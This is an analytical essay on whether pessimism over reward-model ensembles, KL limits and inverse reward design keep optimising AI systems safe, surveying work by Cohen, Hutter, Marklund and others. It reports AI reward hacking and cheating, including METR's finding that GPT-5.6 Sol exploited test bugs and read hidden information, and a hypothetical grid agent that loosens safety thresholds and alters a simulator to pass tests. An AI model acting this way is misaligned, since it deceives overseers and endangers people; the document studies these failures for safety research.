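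A light-tailed shared error is less dangerous. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, no policy with a KL budget of K can raise the average error by more than s√(2K), whatever search method the optimiser uses. With s at 1 and a budget of 8 nats, the limit is 4 points. That could still be enough to rank bad outputs above good ones, but the limit grows only with the square root of the budget.

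Existing measurements do not show which case applies, because Kwa and colleagues tested reward models one at a time. One way to investigate is to examine the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. If every reward model adds a point for each extra hundred words, the shared error is heavy-tailed only if the length of the policy's outputs is. The error would then be hard to exploit within a small KL budget if the policy very rarely writes long answers, but not if it sometimes writes enormously long ones.

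### What a KL limit takes for granted

A KL limit also prevents harmful behaviour only if the starting policy makes that behaviour very unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy trained to imitate people will not reliably make it unlikely in unfamiliar situations. For example, an imitator with a limited record of a person's actions might give a 1% probability to pressing a particular button, even if the person would never press it. A new policy that presses the button 1% of the time then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

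Cohen and colleagues develop this into a theorem about an idealised imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those that take less code to write down.

1. For each hypothesis about the person, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until a certain unprecedented event and then predicts behaviour that obtains nearly the maximum reward.
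2. Until the event happens, the data fit both hypotheses equally well. If the second needs L extra bits of code, it keeps at least 2⁻ᴸ of the first one's weight.
3. After the event, a policy can therefore switch permanently to this reward-maximising behaviour at a total KL cost of about 0.69L nats.

If the extra code takes 20 bits, the switch incurs a penalty of about 14 nats, however long the policy runs afterwards. Such a small, fixed penalty is dangerous when the reward is imperfect and obtaining nearly all of it requires harmful behaviour. More data about the person would help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of these events grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

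No real language model is an imitator of this kind, so the paper also includes an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a policy based on the same model played a teacher. A small classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the reward. The policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens.

With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was better than risking a negative one. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy partly learned the same behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

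A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the original model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student like this. The experiment supports their claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviours that people would not show. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour is itself simple, on which the theorem also depends. The experiment also used a crude reward without pessimism. Some reward models in a varied ensemble would probably have given a silent teacher a low score.

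Their remedy is a form of pessimism. For each action, a pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If the true model is one of these, that probability is never higher than the person's own. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person, and cannot do anything the person would never do. The requirement that the plausible models include the true one plays the same role as coverage, but applies to probabilities instead of rewards.

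Wherever the plausible models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare over time. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble might approximate it, but where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one without a strong argument that it includes every relevant possibility.

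### Frontier models and their graders

Recent frontier models are capable enough to exploit the checks on their work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to improve a result. The model sometimes obtained information that was supposed to be hidden from it.

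The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

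METR's evaluation shows that a capable policy will sometimes exploit a grader. It does not show that such a policy can defeat pessimism, because the graders were not pessimistic ensembles and METR was testing a finished model, not training one against them. Whether an ensemble would have resisted depends on what information its members had. If they all scored the work from the same misleading test results, they would probably all overrate it. If one of them also received the record of the model's actions, it might detect the cheating as METR did, and under the minimum rule its low score would determine the reward.

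Results from one model also cannot establish that cheating increases with capability, and METR notes that the prompts and software around a model affect how often it cheats. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication, so the summary is unlikely to exaggerate the problem. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that more serious problems would also be noticed. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports METR's warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

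Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them and not mention it. A fall in detected cheating could likewise mean that a model cheats less or that its cheating goes unnoticed, and a reward model trained on what its designers detect would miss what they miss.

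### Whether a good agent looks for its evaluator's errors

So far, a stronger optimiser has meant one that is better at obtaining high scores. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of 2022 essays, including *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, that a capable agent need not aim at high scores at all. He compares a child who cares about working hard at school with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and becomes harder to supervise as he gets cleverer. The first has no such reason, because fooling his mother is not a way of working hard.

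Turner argues that it is a mistake to give an agent the goal of scoring well on an evaluation and then try to make the evaluation impossible to fool. People can value kindness without a foolproof test for it, and they don't normally search for the act that would best deceive their own sense of what is kind.

A sufficiently strong optimiser may not reach the outputs that every reward model overrates. An agent with good aims of its own could be extremely capable and still avoid them. The reward models would then only need to be accurate enough for training to produce such an agent, which is a weaker requirement than being accurate about everything the agent could later do.

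This disagreement is part of a wider dispute about whether safety properties must withstand an adversary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that designers need to think like computer security experts and treat a system as unsafe until they have a good argument that clever attacks will fail. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that security is a poor model for AI alignment because computer systems face attackers from the start, whereas an AI system becomes its designers' adversary only if its training has already gone wrong. Both agree that designers should not build a system that looks for ways around its own safeguards.

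*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by the research organisation FAR AI, considers a main system trained using helper systems, such as reward models. Training makes the main system more likely to do whatever the helpers score highly, including things they score highly by mistake. The essay argues that the training process can therefore search for the helpers' errors even if the main system has no intention of exploiting them. It also points to a vulnerability in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers had trained an adversary that could beat KataGo by creating positions it misjudged, although the adversary was a poor Go player in general.

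The experiments with small policies support FAR AI's argument. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the policies doubled the length of their summaries, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the teacher stopped talking. Neither result depends on the policy understanding its evaluator or wanting to deceive it.

A defender of Turner's view can answer that training reinforces only what the policy does. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per sample, a training run with ten million samples has about a 1% chance of producing it. An agent that avoids exploits keeps them rare, so training rarely reinforces them. This answer is most convincing for exploits that require a deliberate and unusual act, such as interfering with a test.

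This argument is less convincing for errors that a policy can approach gradually. An agent that sincerely wanted to write good summaries would still write some slightly longer than others. If every reward model preferred the longer ones, training would favour them at each step, and the agent could end up exploiting an error without ever looking for one.

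## The argument that no fixed set of reward models covers unforeseen failures

Designers can correct a reward model's preference for long answers once they notice it. Situations they never considered are harder to guard against, although pessimism sometimes handles these well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target across open ground. Its designer expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass. After deployment the robot meets lava, which she forgot to penalise. A robot that optimises the function as written may drive straight through the lava.

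### Why a pessimistic robot avoids lava

Inverse reward design treats the designer's function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let φ count the cells of each terrain on a route, and let the true reward of the route be w·φ, where w holds one weight per terrain. If φ̃ is the average count that results from following the designer's function in the training environment, the probability that the true weights are w is proportional to

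prior(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β expresses how competent the designer is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the functions she could have written instead.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route there. The lava weight therefore affects neither exp(β w·φ̃) nor Z(w). The robot can learn from the inference that grass is worse than dirt, but its uncertainty about the lava weight is unchanged.

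This uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot is averse to risk. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 points, each dirt cell subtracts 0.1, and the lava weight is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, while a long route crosses twelve dirt cells. The short route has the higher average score, 9.6 to 8.8, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. In the worst case the short route scores only 4.6, so a pessimistic robot takes the long one.

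Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Their robot drew a sample of weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the designer's reward function literally. The same caution would keep it away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that judges actions by their lowest plausible reward needs a reference point for measuring reward. If the designer happens to encode one action's features as all zeros, that action scores zero for certain, and a pessimistic robot chooses it unless the alternative is better under every plausible set of weights. Giving the robot's starting position a value of zero makes the robot tend to stay there when the plausible rewards disagree strongly. In their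 comparison, the best reference point was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training.

### When lava looks like dirt

The pessimistic robot avoids lava because lava looks different in its description of the world. Suppose its sensors record lava as dirt. The short route then appears to cross five dirt cells and scores 9.5 points under every plausible set of weights, more than the long route's 8.8. The robot drives into the lava whether or not it is pessimistic. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the risk-averse robot as one that seeks states whose plausible rewards vary little. The plausible rewards for lava recorded as dirt vary as little as those for real dirt.

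The same problem arises for any set of reward models that use the same features. If two outcomes have identical features, every model gives them the same score, and so does any pessimistic combination of the models. Coverage then requires that score to be no higher than the worse outcome's true reward. In the example, the designer would have to treat everything that looks like dirt as lava, leaving the robot nowhere to go.

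Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot with two sensors that agreed on all the training terrain but disagreed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. Reward functions based on either sensor fitted the training equally well, so the pessimistic robot avoided cells on which the sensors disagreed and went to a target that both recognised. This worked because one sensor could tell lava from the target. If both had registered lava as the target, the robot would have had no reason to avoid it.

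In a more realistic test, the pessimistic robot had no direct indicator of terrain. Each cell gave it 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the reward was a linear function of these raw numbers, the robot did about as well as it had with an explicit lava feature. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, with a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. This only partly tests the familiar-looking case, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the decline to a harder inference problem, not simply to mislabelled lava.

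They acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the set includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot recorded each cell only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear function of those amounts would represent the designer's wishes well. They also assume that designers' mistakes are random, and leave systematic ones for later work.

### The general argument

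The lava example suggests an argument against relying on any fixed set of reward models:

1. Designers and their data determine in advance which differences between outcomes the reward models take into account.
2. Some harms depend on differences that none of the plausible reward models takes into account.
3. A capable system can reach outcomes in which those differences matter.
4. When the reward models cannot tell a harmful outcome from a harmless one, the system has some reason to choose the harmful one.

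If all four premises hold, the system chooses an outcome whose pessimistic score is higher than its true reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more practical example. A coding agent maintains the software that manages an electricity grid, and its reward depends on few outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. If an ensemble of reward models received only the outage counts and test results, every model in it would give the agent a high reward while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew.

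The first premise is strongest when the relevant information never reaches the reward models. If they receive the full record of the agent's work and still give it a high reward, the problem is what they learned, and a broader set of models could solve it.

Designers can weaken the second premise by correcting failures as they find them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch an objective against any particular failure, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

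Greater capability makes the third premise more likely to be true. As long as people run the grid and nobody tampers with the simulator, few outages and good test results are reasonable evidence of safety. An incompetent agent would not make that evidence less reliable, because it would struggle even to write a code change that the utility would accept. A capable agent can produce few outages and good test results even when the grid is unsafe.

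The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If the reward models cannot distinguish two outcomes, they score both equally, so the reward gives the system no reason to prefer the harmful one. Any such preference must have another source, usually that the harmful outcome takes less effort to reach. For example, loosening a threshold is easier than preventing faults, and the route through the lava is seven cells shorter. The argument is therefore most convincing where a harmful shortcut is easier or more reliable than doing the work properly, as it often is.

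### How much information a safe objective needs

These premises explain how failures can occur but not how much information would prevent them. Marklund and colleagues study this question for a highly capable agent with a fixed objective. In their model, an outcome is a whole future history, such as all the requests, data and logs that the coding agent will encounter. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Before the agent learns about its environment, the designer gives it an objective that assigns a score to every outcome. The agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest average score.

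They compare the result with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's values. They describe it as useless but benign. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second, V̄, is the best average true reward from an agent that fully understands its environment but optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's values. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

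Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it. They choose a safety threshold V† between the two and count any average true reward below it as catastrophic. The gap between the baselines is an assumption, supported by examples like the robot.

They define the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might turn out to be in. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. For the agent's average true reward to reach V†, the number of bits of information that the objective contains about the true reward must be at least

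KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄₊)) / p

Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and KL is the divergence between two such coins, in bits. V̄₊ is the average true reward under the unrelated objective, with negative rewards counted as zero. The paper's main theorem replaces V̄₊ with a simpler upper limit, V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under that objective. This makes the bound slightly weaker.

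A simplified version of their proof shows where the two parts of the bound come from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the objective has to be useful in all of them. Without any information, the highest-scoring outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes

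0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

for each group, or about 2.33 million bits for all of them. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which has to list enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable.

The bound is largest when each outcome is hard to attain. If the agent could bring about any outcome, p would be 1 and the bound would fall to 2.33 bits, since identifying one good outcome would be enough. The difficulty arises because the agent can exploit whatever possibilities exist and the designer cannot predict them.

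The total in this example is about 290 kilobytes, which is large but not prohibitive. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, roughly 50 times the number of labelled pairs in Coste and colleagues' experiments. But reward models usually start from language models trained on huge amounts of human writing, and anything they retain from it about human values also counts towards the total. The bound is only a minimum, so an objective can contain that much information and still be unsafe.

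Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming much larger quantities. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the KL term to reach one terabyte with V† at 0.5, V̄₊ would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). V̄₊ could be that small if almost every possible history is meaningless noise, as almost every possible arrangement of pixels is. But this doesn't follow from the theorem, and without such a small value the required dataset would be large but not impossible to obtain.

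### When a crude objective is useful

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, that an objective with very little information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited. The limit is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, except that the starting policy P₀ picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and a weight λ multiplies the average score instead of the penalty. A larger λ therefore means stronger optimisation. For any amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing no more than that amount and a value of λ that together give an average true reward above V₀. The theorem requires finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true reward.

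The proof uses an objective equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, with η small enough to keep the information within the limit. When λ is zero, the agent follows P₀ and obtains V₀. As λ increases from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the policies in P₀. The noise doesn't affect this rate because it is independent of the true reward. If η is 0.1 and the average variance is 0.01, this rate is 0.001 per unit of λ.

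This fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the true reward rises before it falls. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable objective and λ exist. It gives designers no way to find that λ, to check whether the objective they already have is suitable, or to tell whether the improvement would be large enough to matter.

### Whether the theorem applies to pessimism

Marklund and colleagues do not discuss pessimistic scores, so the conclusions here extend their reasoning and are not results from their paper.

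The simplest case is a minimum taken separately for each outcome. If five reward models are fixed before the agent learns its environment, their minimum also gives every outcome a fixed score, so the theorem applies to it directly, as it does to any other objective. The same is true of the mean minus a standard deviation. Neither can contain more information about the true reward than the five models together, which can't contain more than the data and pretraining behind them.

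Suppose a designer takes any objective and replaces each outcome's score with the average true reward that outcome would have, given that objective. As one step in their argument, Marklund and colleagues prove that this replacement never reduces the agent's average true reward. In their setting, taking the minimum over a set of reward models therefore cannot do better on average than using an exact estimate based on the same information. Real designers have only inexact estimates, so pessimism may still protect them from errors in those estimates, but it cannot supply missing information.

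Taking the worst case over whole policies differs from taking it for each outcome. Suppose one reward model gives outcome X a reward of 1 and outcome Y a reward of 0, while another does the reverse. The minimum for each outcome is 0, so every policy scores 0 under those minimums. But a policy that leads to X half the time and Y half the time averages 0.5 under both models, so its worst case is 0.5, while a policy that always leads to X, or always to Y, has a worst case of 0. No fixed scores for X and Y could rank the mixed policy above both others, because its average score would be midway between theirs.

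The bound appears to extend to this rule, although the theorem as stated does not cover it. The rule judges a policy only by the probabilities of its outcomes, and the theorem assumes that the set of attainable probability distributions carries no information about the true reward. An agent that maximised the exact estimate of the true reward would do at least as well on average as an agent following the pessimistic rule. If the first agent needs 2.33 million bits of data to reach the threshold, the pessimistic agent needs at least as many.

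Falling back on a trusted policy avoids this problem. A system that always follows one of the best uninformed policies obtains V₀, which is at or above the safety threshold, without any information about the true reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows particular policies to be connected with good outcomes even if the set of attainable outcomes is not. For example, people may know from experience that the grid runs acceptably under its current procedures without being able to describe in advance every future in which it does.

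A pessimistic system could use this knowledge by following the trusted policy unless another policy's worst-case reward exceeded the trusted policy's known value. If the true reward of unfamiliar outcomes were unrelated to anything in the data, and the uncertainty set reflected this, their worst-case rewards would be very low and the system would keep to the trusted policy. The lava robot does something similar when its starting position is the reference point, as does the agent described earlier that can hand decisions to a mentor. The independence assumption that makes a safe objective so hard to obtain would therefore help this kind of pessimism, because it would make unfamiliar outcomes easy to recognise as uncertain.

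The missing-distinction argument is a stronger objection to such a system. A grid with loosened thresholds and a modified simulator would look like a familiar success, so the reward models would agree about it and the system would not fall back on the trusted policy.

### If values are related across outcomes

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. If this were literally true of text, reward models could do no better than chance at predicting preferences for outputs they had never seen, but those in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments did much better.

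Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version that allows some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into categories known in advance. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across categories. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest attainability of any category, meaning the probability that a fully informed agent could bring about some outcome in it. If the most attainable category could be reached with probability 10%, the bound in the earlier example would fall from 2.33 million bits to 23 bits.

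They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a category is attainable or none is, so a category is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

This may be true of very similar outcomes, but it is less plausible for broad categories. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound remains at 2.33 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits if no other category is easier to attain. For example, "the grid runs normally for a year" covers an enormous number of possible logs. A competent agent could produce some log of that kind in most circumstances,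 even though any particular log is almost impossible to produce on purpose.

The force of the theorem therefore depends on how broad the categories of about equally good outcomes are. Designers also have to know those categories, as the second version of the theorem assumes. If "runs normally" includes years in which the agent loosened the safety thresholds, the outcomes in that category do not all have the same true reward. The reward models could then all make the same mistake of generalising confidently from safe years to dangerous ones.

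Both versions also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences during deployment as one way to relax this assumption. They note that developers usually train a system with reinforcement learning and then freeze its parameters before deployment. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising an objective during use, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. The theorem does not establish when such a system would be safe.

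## The reply that a broad enough set does cover them

The case against a fixed set assumes that designers decide in advance which differences between outcomes their models take into account. Designers could avoid much of that decision by making the set enormous. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter include every world a computer could simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. They prove that an agent that plans for the worst case across enough of these worlds will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what the catastrophe is.

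### Planning for the worst plausible world

A world-model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and observed so far and its next action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two world-models can assign the same probabilities to observations but different probabilities to rewards, so a set of world-models can also represent uncertainty about the reward.

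At each moment the agent goes through four steps:

1. It updates a weight for every world-model. The weights start at fixed values that add up to one. Each new observation multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gave to it, and the agent then rescales the weights. This is Bayes' rule.
2. It takes world-models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β. Here β is a share of belief, such as 95%, and has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.
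3. It works out each policy's expected future reward in each of these models, with later rewards discounted, and keeps the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value. The agent's own plan is the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It decides whether to let a mentor act instead. The mentor is a person, or a policy already known to be safe. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If that beats the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the best pessimistic value is zero.

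Suppose that four world-models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 95%. The worst-case set contains the first three. An untried shortcut has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in those models, and the usual routine has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The shortcut is much better on average, but the agent prefers the routine because its pessimistic value is 0.4 and the shortcut's is 0. If the agent calculates that the mentor would obtain 0.7, and the random margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the mentor has a 15% chance of taking over.

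### Why the agent avoids harms that nobody described

Let E be any event that the agent's history and next action determine, such as modifying the simulator that tests its work. Let μ be the true world-model, with a starting weight of w(μ). Now consider another world-model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. The proof has five steps:

1. μ_E is among the world-models that the agent considers. A program for μ_E only has to run the true model and check at each moment whether E has happened, so it stays within the limits if E is easy enough to check.
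2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its starting value, c_E.
3. The true model's weight can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
4. The world-models outside the worst-case set have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, μ_E must be in the set.
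5. In μ_E, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its pessimistic value is zero. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that policy. If none does, the mentor acts.

The agent can therefore cause E for the first time only if the true model's weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. The probability that this ever happens is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

The denominator is the starting weight of μ_E. The pessimistic value of an action that causes E cannot exceed its true value, because no value on this scale is below zero. The agent thus gets coverage for E without any information about how bad E is.

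This answers much of the argument about the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid. That agent's reward depended only on outages and test results, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent considers its whole history, including its own actions. If β is high enough, the worst-case set contains one model in which loosening a threshold for the first time ends all reward, and another in which changing the simulator for the first time does. The agent therefore leaves both alone, even if no designer suspected that the simulator was a weak point.

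The proof also shows why caution need not fade as data accumulate. Cohen and Hutter show that all the models in the worst-case set eventually agree with the truth about what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows, but they need not agree about what would happen if it did something else. Since μ_E makes the same predictions as μ as long as E is avoided, no amount of experience without E can remove μ_E from the set.

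### The price of protection

How high β has to be depends on how complicated E is. A common choice is to halve a world-model's starting weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If E takes 20 extra bits, c_E is about one in a million. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01, μ_E starts with about 10⁻⁸, and keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹⁰. The requirement becomes much stricter for more complicated events:

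| Extra bits needed to describe E | Largest 1 − β that keeps the failure bound at 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ |

A single value of β protects against many events at once. In the proof, chance affects only how low the true model's weight ever falls, and if the weight stays high enough for one event, it stays high enough for every simpler one. A β that suits a 20-bit event therefore covers every event of 20 bits or fewer, perhaps a million of them, and the chance of failing on at least one is still 1%.

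Letting the mentor act alone before the agent takes over can raise the true model's weight. But raising it from 0.01 to nearly 1 offsets only about seven bits of complexity, and the mentor's data cannot change c_E unless the mentor causes E.

A worst-case set this large also contains many false alarms. It might include a world in which all reward stops the first time the agent updates the grid's software on 29 February. The agent has no evidence against this, so it treats the update exactly as it treats tampering with the simulator. Only the mentor can rule this world out, by performing the update and still receiving a reward above zero.

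Even that may not be enough, because "the second update on 29 February" has also never happened and takes only a few more bits to describe. If an action takes 10 bits to describe and β covers 20, the remaining 10 bits can specify roughly a thousand repetitions, so the agent might leave the action to its mentor about a thousand times before taking it over.

A strict β is less of a problem where evidence accumulates quickly. After 33 observations, a rival model that assigns each one half the probability the true model does will have about one ten-billionth of the true model's weight. So the agent can learn the ordinary consequences of ordinary actions fairly soon, even when 1 − β is 10⁻¹⁰.

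Less pessimism may also be enough when the harmful and harmless explanations of the reward are both simple. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts high reward when the operators are satisfied, and another predicts high reward when certain keys are pressed, by whatever means. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously expects little reward from seizing it, because that would leave the operators unsatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and say that such reassuring arguments need more rigour.

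### How well the agent performs

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the pessimistic agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of consulting the mentor tends to zero. So in the long run, the agent does not satisfy the safety theorem merely by never acting on its own. Roughly, the agent keeps asking while the mentor might do better, and it learns from each request what the mentor's actions lead to. In time the pessimistic value of copying the mentor approaches its true value, and the agent's own plan has a pessimistic value at least that high.

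The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

These results set no time limit. Cohen and Hutter know of no method with a useful performance guarantee after a fixed number of steps in worlds this general, partly because such worlds can contain traps from which no agent recovers. The wait could be very long, because fairly simple unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Each such event could make a strictly pessimistic agent defer to its mentor again.

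It is also uncertain whether the agent would do much better than a human mentor. As evidence that it would, Cohen and Hutter suggest that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, but that comparison suits an agent with β at 99%. With 1 − β at 10⁻¹⁰, the relevant patterns are those with less than about a one-in-ten-billion chance of being a coincidence, and people probably leave fewer of those unexploited. The agent would also be of limited use in an emergency that required an unprecedented response, since it would have to leave that response to the mentor.

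An agent that only matched its mentor would have little advantage over one trained to imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could cause human extinction, and concludes that they are flawed. If that is right, the case for a pessimistic agent depends on how far it can surpass people without losing the protection that pessimism provides.

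### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem requires the true world-model to be among those the agent considers. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that the true reward is linear in a few known features, because the agent considers every model within the limits on time and memory. The requirement may still fail, because the real world contains other computers, possibly including ones that reason as this agent does, and a program within the limits may be unable to predict them exactly. If the agent has only an approximately correct model, the ratio between that model's weight and its catastrophic twin's would still stay fixed, but both could lose their weight to models that predict better.

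The history and the next action must also determine whether E happens. The theorem cannot help a robot whose sensors record lava as dirt, because "stepping on something that looks like dirt" has already happened many times. It can cover delayed harm, since "taking an action that will probably cause a blackout next year" counts as an event. But recognising such an event from the history might take a long program and a lot of computation.

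Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a real catastrophe. If the true world-model already represents people, a short addition might pick out actions that are likely to kill many of them. Describing the same harm in terms of raw camera images could take far more bits. The description also gets longer when the harmful action resembles a familiar one. If a mentor routinely adjusts the grid's thresholds for good reasons, adjusting them has a precedent, and the agent is protected only by some more specific event, such as loosening a threshold beyond the range the mentor has used.

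The mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe itself, not recognise danger in the agent's plans. But the agent hands over control in the least familiar situations, where a person is also most likely to make a mistake. A mistake could also set a harmful precedent. If the mentor approves a chemical whose harmful effects appear ten years later, the rewards look normal in the meantime, so the models that predicted immediate disaster lose weight and the agent may start approving the chemical too.

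Exact Bayesian inference is the assumption furthest from practice. The agent must weigh an unlimited number of programs and plan against all the important ones, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is intractable except for very simple sets of models. Approximating the set with a few random draws would lose the protection. Even if the true model eventually had nearly all the weight, μ_E would have only about a millionth of the weight for a 20-bit event, so five models drawn at random would include μ_E about five times in a million.

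### Searching for the worst plausible model

An approximation therefore has to search for the models that matter. The essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes training an adversary to do this. The adversary learns a world-model that must predict past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model, while trying to give the agent low rewards. The agent trains inside this world-model, then acts in the real world and collects more data for the next round. Allowing the adversary's model to fit the data less closely makes the agent more pessimistic.

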